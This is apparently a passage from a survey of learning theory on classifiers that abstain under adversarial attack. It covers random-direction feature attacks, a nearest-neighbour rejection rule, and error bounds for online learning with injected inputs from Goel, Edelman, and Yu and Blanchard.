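Another way to allow unlimited movement is to restrict its direction. *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) studies a network that turns each input into a list of numbers, called features, and computes the class from them in its last step. A tiny change to the input can move the features a long way, so the paper lets the attacker move them any distance, but only along a random direction or within a random subspace. The true class stays the same.

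A classifier that must always answer cannot withstand an attacker who can change inputs by any amount. If the boundary between two classes is flat, nearly every straight line crosses it, so the attacker can move an input far enough to reach the other class. Bending the boundary around one class protects that class but exposes the other.

The general proof uses a ball so large that nearly all the data lie close to its centre. At least one class fills no more than half of the ball, so a random point in the ball has a different label from an example of that class at least about half the time. Picking a random point also picks a random direction from the example. The attacker therefore succeeds with a probability close to 1/2 or higher for almost every example of that class, however well the features separate the classes.

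A simple rule with rejection avoids the problem. The classifier finds the training example whose features are closest to the input's and outputs that example's class if the distance is below a threshold τ. Otherwise it rejects the input. It therefore answers only inside small balls around the training examples, and a random line through a space with many dimensions is very unlikely to hit a small ball.

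Let r be the distance from the input's features to the nearest training example of another class, m the number of training examples, N the number of features and k the dimension of the attacker's subspace. If τ is small compared with r · √(1 − k/N), the chance that the attacker gets a wrong answer accepted is at most

m · ( cτ / (r · √(1 − k/N)) )^(N − k)

for some constant c. As an illustration, take c = 1, N = 100, m = 50,000 and τ = r/10. The bound is about 5 in a billion when the attacker controls 80 random dimensions, 0.5 at 90 and above 1 at 95. The rule thus needs well-separated classes, many features and an attacker who controls clearly fewer dimensions than there are. It also rejects any clean input whose features lie further than τ from every training example, so a very small τ would make it useless.

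The rule is easy to compute because it only compares the input with the training examples. The assumption of a random direction is doubtful, because an attacker who knows the network can use gradients to steer the features towards a chosen class, as Vashagh and Razavi-Far's attack on their verifier does. The model seems more realistic for changes in brightness, contrast or rotation, which Balcan and colleagues suggest it may also describe.

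### Inputs that arrive one at a time

In 2023, Goel and colleagues introduced a setting for systems that must decide on each input as it arrives. In each of T rounds, the attacker either lets through a clean input from a fixed distribution or injects an input of their choice. The learner labels the input or rejects it, then sees the correct label, but never finds out whether the input was clean. Any wrong label counts as an error, and so does rejecting a clean input. The true labelling rule again belongs to a class with VC dimension d.

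Unlike Rejectron, the learner starts without a clean training set and learns partly from the attacker's inputs, but the attacker can't falsify the labels.

Goel and colleagues proved that a learner who knows the clean distribution makes at most on the order of d² · log T errors in total. This learner needs exact answers to questions about the distribution, and estimating those answers in the obvious way could take a number of samples that grows as T raised to a power proportional to d. For a learner who doesn't know the distribution, they proved bounds of about √T only for classes with a VC dimension of 1 and for axis-aligned rectangles.

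Two papers from February 2026 address the gap. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) proves that a learner that doesn't know the distribution can't do better than about √T, even when the VC dimension is 1.

The proof uses a hidden path through a tree in which every node has many children. Nodes on the path are positive and all others are negative. The T rounds form about √T blocks, and each block shows random children of the next node on the path, only one of which is positive. One block, chosen at random, contains the clean inputs, and the attacker injects the rest. The learner can't tell which block is clean, so a rejection has about a 1/√T chance of being an error. Until the positive child appears, answering "negative" is wrong with about the same probability. The expected number of errors over all rounds is therefore on the order of √T, whether the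 learner rejects or answers "negative".

Edelman and Goel prove an upper bound by giving the learner a score that measures how much uncertainty remains after the labels seen so far. The learner answers only when a mistake would lower the score by a guaranteed amount, which limits the number of mistakes. The score combines many small subsets of past inputs, so an attacker can't easily use injected inputs to make the learner reject many clean ones. For linear classifiers in the plane, the upper bound on total error is about T^(2/3).

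*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) covers every class with a finite VC dimension if the attacker fixes all injections in advance. Its algorithm, AbstainBoost, combines many weak learners and has a parameter α between 0 and 1/3. It makes at most about T^(3α) mistakes and rejects at most about d² · T^(1−α) clean inputs, ignoring logarithms. Both bounds grow as T^(3/4) when α = 1/4. The result extends to attackers who adapt to the learner's decisions if the class has additional structure, as linear classifiers in any number of dimensions do.

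The table compares how the total number of errors grows with T, leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and the dependence on dimension.

| Functions | Attacker | Growth of errors | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension 1 | adapts | √T, the best possible | Goel and colleagues; Edelman and Goel |
| Linear, in the plane | adapts | T^(2/3) | Edelman and Goel |
| Linear, any dimension | adapts | T^(3/4) | Yu and Blanchard |
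| Any finite VC dimension | fixed in advance | T^(3/4) | Yu and Blanchard |

For a million inputs, the three rates come to 1,000, 10,000 and about 32,000 errors, but these figures leave out factors that matter a great deal. AbstainBoost's bound on rejections includes the logarithm of T, raised to the power 5/3, which is about 80 for a million rounds. Even with a VC dimension of 1 and all other constants equal to 1, the bound at α = 1/4 stays above T until several hundred million rounds.

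The theorems also cover only the number of errors, not computing time, so they do not show that either algorithm is practical. For example, if Edelman and Goel's score used subsets of three past inputs, computing it directly after a million rounds would involve more than 10¹⁷ subsets.

A variant of AbstainBoost that receives the correct label only when it makes a prediction has nearly the same guarantees, so it suits a service that never checks the inputs it rejects. Yu and Blanchard leave open whether a learner facing an adaptive attacker can keep both kinds of error well below T for every class with a finite VC dimension.
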